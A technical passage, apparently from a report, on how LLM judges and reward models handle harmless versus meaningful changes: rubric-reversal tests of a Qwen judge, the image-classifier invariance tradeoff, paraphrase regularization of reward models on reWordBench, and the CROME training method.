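*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tests for over-invariance by reversing the rubric instead of changing the text. The experiment's only judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept its verdict after the reversal for 83.2 percent of Gemma's 1,000 responses and 67.8 percent of LLaMA's.

Whether an unchanged verdict is an error depends on how the rubric was reversed. If "states the correct dose" becomes "does not state the correct dose", every response passes exactly one of the two rubrics, so the verdict should change. If it becomes "states a wrong dose", a response that mentions no dose fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. On a graded scale, even an exact reversal can leave the correct score unchanged, because a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale is still a 3 when the scale is reversed.

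Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were of the kind that such a gap could excuse:

| Verdicts under the two rubrics | Gemma's responses | LLaMA's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One pass and one fail | 168 | 322 |
| Fail under both | 824 | 646 |
| Pass under both | 8 | 31 |

The passes are more revealing, because no response can rightly pass both rubrics under either kind of reversal. The judge passed 133 of Gemma's responses under one version of the rubric and 51 under the opposite version. Of those 51, it also passed 8 (16 percent) under the first version, slightly more than the 13 percent of all Gemma's responses that it passed under that version. For LLaMA's responses, the corresponding figures were 31 and 28 percent. Responses that passed one rubric were therefore no less likely to pass its opposite.

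This pattern is better evidence that the judge was not applying the rubrics properly than the 83.2 percent is, because a judge that simply failed most responses could also produce that percentage. However, there were few passes, and Mistral-7B may have written some "opposites" that a response can rightly satisfy together with the original.

A companion experiment avoids the ambiguity by keeping the rubric fixed. Mistral-7B wrote one response that should satisfy the rubric and one that should violate it, for 493 usable pairs. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7 percent of pairs, reversed those verdicts in 17.8 percent, passed both in 21.7 percent and failed both in 22.7 percent. A measure such as R, which counts any change of verdict as sensitivity, would score this judge at 55.5 percent, so a directional test must also check which way the verdict changed. Some of the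 responses may not have satisfied or violated the rubric as intended, and both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

### What training for invariance can cost

Developers can train a model to ignore harmless changes, but they have to decide which changes are harmless. Earlier research on image recognition showed how this can go wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers of handwritten digits trained to resist small changes to the pixels.

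This kind of training trains the classifier to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of the original. Let ε\* be the distance from an image of a 3 to the nearest image that people would call a different digit. If ε is larger than ε\*, the classifier is trained to call that other digit a 3. If ε is smaller, the classifier may still misclassify the 3 after a larger change that leaves it a 3, such as a slight shift to one side. No value of ε avoids both errors unless every image of a 3 is closer to the original than any image of another digit.

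A distance with that property for every image would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label a new image by finding the nearest labeled example. Similarly, a tester could score any text reply correctly with one example reply for each score level and a validator that always correctly determined whether two replies deserve the same score. Real validation is easier, since validators usually compare a text only with an edited version of itself.

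One classifier came with a proof that it would keep the correct label for at least 87 percent of the test images of digits after any change up to ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues made 100 changed images within that limit. The classifier gave the original label for 96 percent of them, but its labels matched people's labels for the changed images only 63 percent of the time (60 in the paper's introduction). On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, agreement fell to 12 percent. The proof was correct, but it covered only the original labels, and many of the changed images now showed a different digit.

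Training with a larger ε made the problem worse. On the changed images that people relabeled, classifiers trained this way agreed with people less often, and an ordinary classifier agreed with them more often than any of the specially trained ones. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, because those changes preserve the label, but it did not fully remove the problem.

#### Training a reward model on paraphrases

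For text, Wu and colleagues used paraphrases instead of a distance. They trained a reward model to match a human score s for a response y and to give a paraphrase ỹ a similar score, by minimizing the average of

$$(RM(x, y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(RM(x, y) - RM(x, \tilde{y}))^2$$

The second part, called regularization, penalizes any difference between the two scores, and α, set to 10, controls its weight. Suppose the human score is 4. A model that gives the original a 4 and the paraphrase a 3.5 has a loss of 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. A model that gives both a 3 has a loss of 1 + 0 = 1. With this much weight on invariance, a model that is equally wrong about both texts can have a lower loss than one that is right about the original and slightly off on the paraphrase.

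The table compares an ordinarily trained model with the regularized one on the original benchmark and on the transformed versions in *reWordBench*.

| Category | Accuracy on unchanged items | Accuracy on transformed items | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 points |
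| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 points |

On Chat, the drop in accuracy from unchanged to transformed items shrank by 7.4 points. Of those points, 4.3 came from better accuracy on transformed items and 3.1 from worse accuracy on unchanged items. On Safety, accuracy fell on both, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell further on unchanged items. A model that picked responses by tossing a coin would have no drop. Wu and colleagues likewise say that robustness needs to be measured alongside quality.

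Regularization made the model better at ranking transformed responses in three of the four categories, and the benefit extended to changes other than paraphrases. But the lower accuracy on unchanged items doesn't prove that the model became over-invariant. The ordinary model may have relied on quirks of the original benchmark, like the reward models that preferred boxed mathematical answers. Losing such a shortcut would lower the regularized model's score without making it a worse judge. The regularized model may also have learned to ignore real differences that the paraphrases had blurred by mistake. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no directional tests in which a small edit made a response worse.

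Training on the paraphrases as extra examples with the same human score, without the penalty for differences, gave a milder result on Chat, with 93.0 percent on unchanged items and 80.8 percent on transformed ones. Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to select the best of 64 responses from another model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as the judge, preferred the regularized model's selections in up to 59 percent of comparisons, which is some evidence that the regularized model had not lost too much sensitivity. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the paraphrases, however, so human readers would have been a more independent check.

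#### Training for both properties

Srivastava and colleagues train reward models on both kinds of pair with a method called CROME, which separates an answer's causal attributes from its spurious ones. A language model lists the causal attributes for a question and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

To teach invariance, CROME mostly keeps the answers the same and changes the question. For example, one reply might say that a kettle can be returned within 30 days and another within 90. If the question becomes how often to water a cactus, neither reply helps, so the reward model learns to treat them as a tie. This avoids the risk that a paraphrase changes something important.

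If Δ is the difference between the model's scores for two answers, the penalties for the two kinds of pair are

$$\text{preference: } -\log \sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{tie: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where σ converts the difference into a probability and, for a preference, Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. The tie penalty is smallest when Δ is zero. A constant judge would do perfectly on the ties, but it would pay 0.69 on every preference, compared with 0.13 for a model that put the better answer two points ahead. Training no longer favors a judge that ignores everything.

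Both kinds of pair seem to matter, since every version of CROME with ties did better than one trained only on the quality changes. Starting from Gemma-2-9B, CROME averaged 87.8 percent accuracy on the original benchmark, compared with 81.2 for ordinary training and 82.5 for RRM, an earlier method for reducing reliance on spurious attributes. It also beat both on 21 of 23 transformations in a reconstruction of *reWordBench*. So invariance training doesn't have to lower average accuracy on unchanged items. But the gains were mainly in safety and reasoning, and in five of the six comparisons with RRM, CROME was less accurate on ordinary chat, by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

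The labels still depend on the criterion. Two replies that say nothing about cacti should tie on relevance, but one may be better written. If the reward model is supposed to judge grammar, labeling them equal would teach it to ignore grammatical errors. CROME treats length and formatting as spurious too, so anyone who wanted a judge of concision or layout would have to reclassify those attributes as causal before training.
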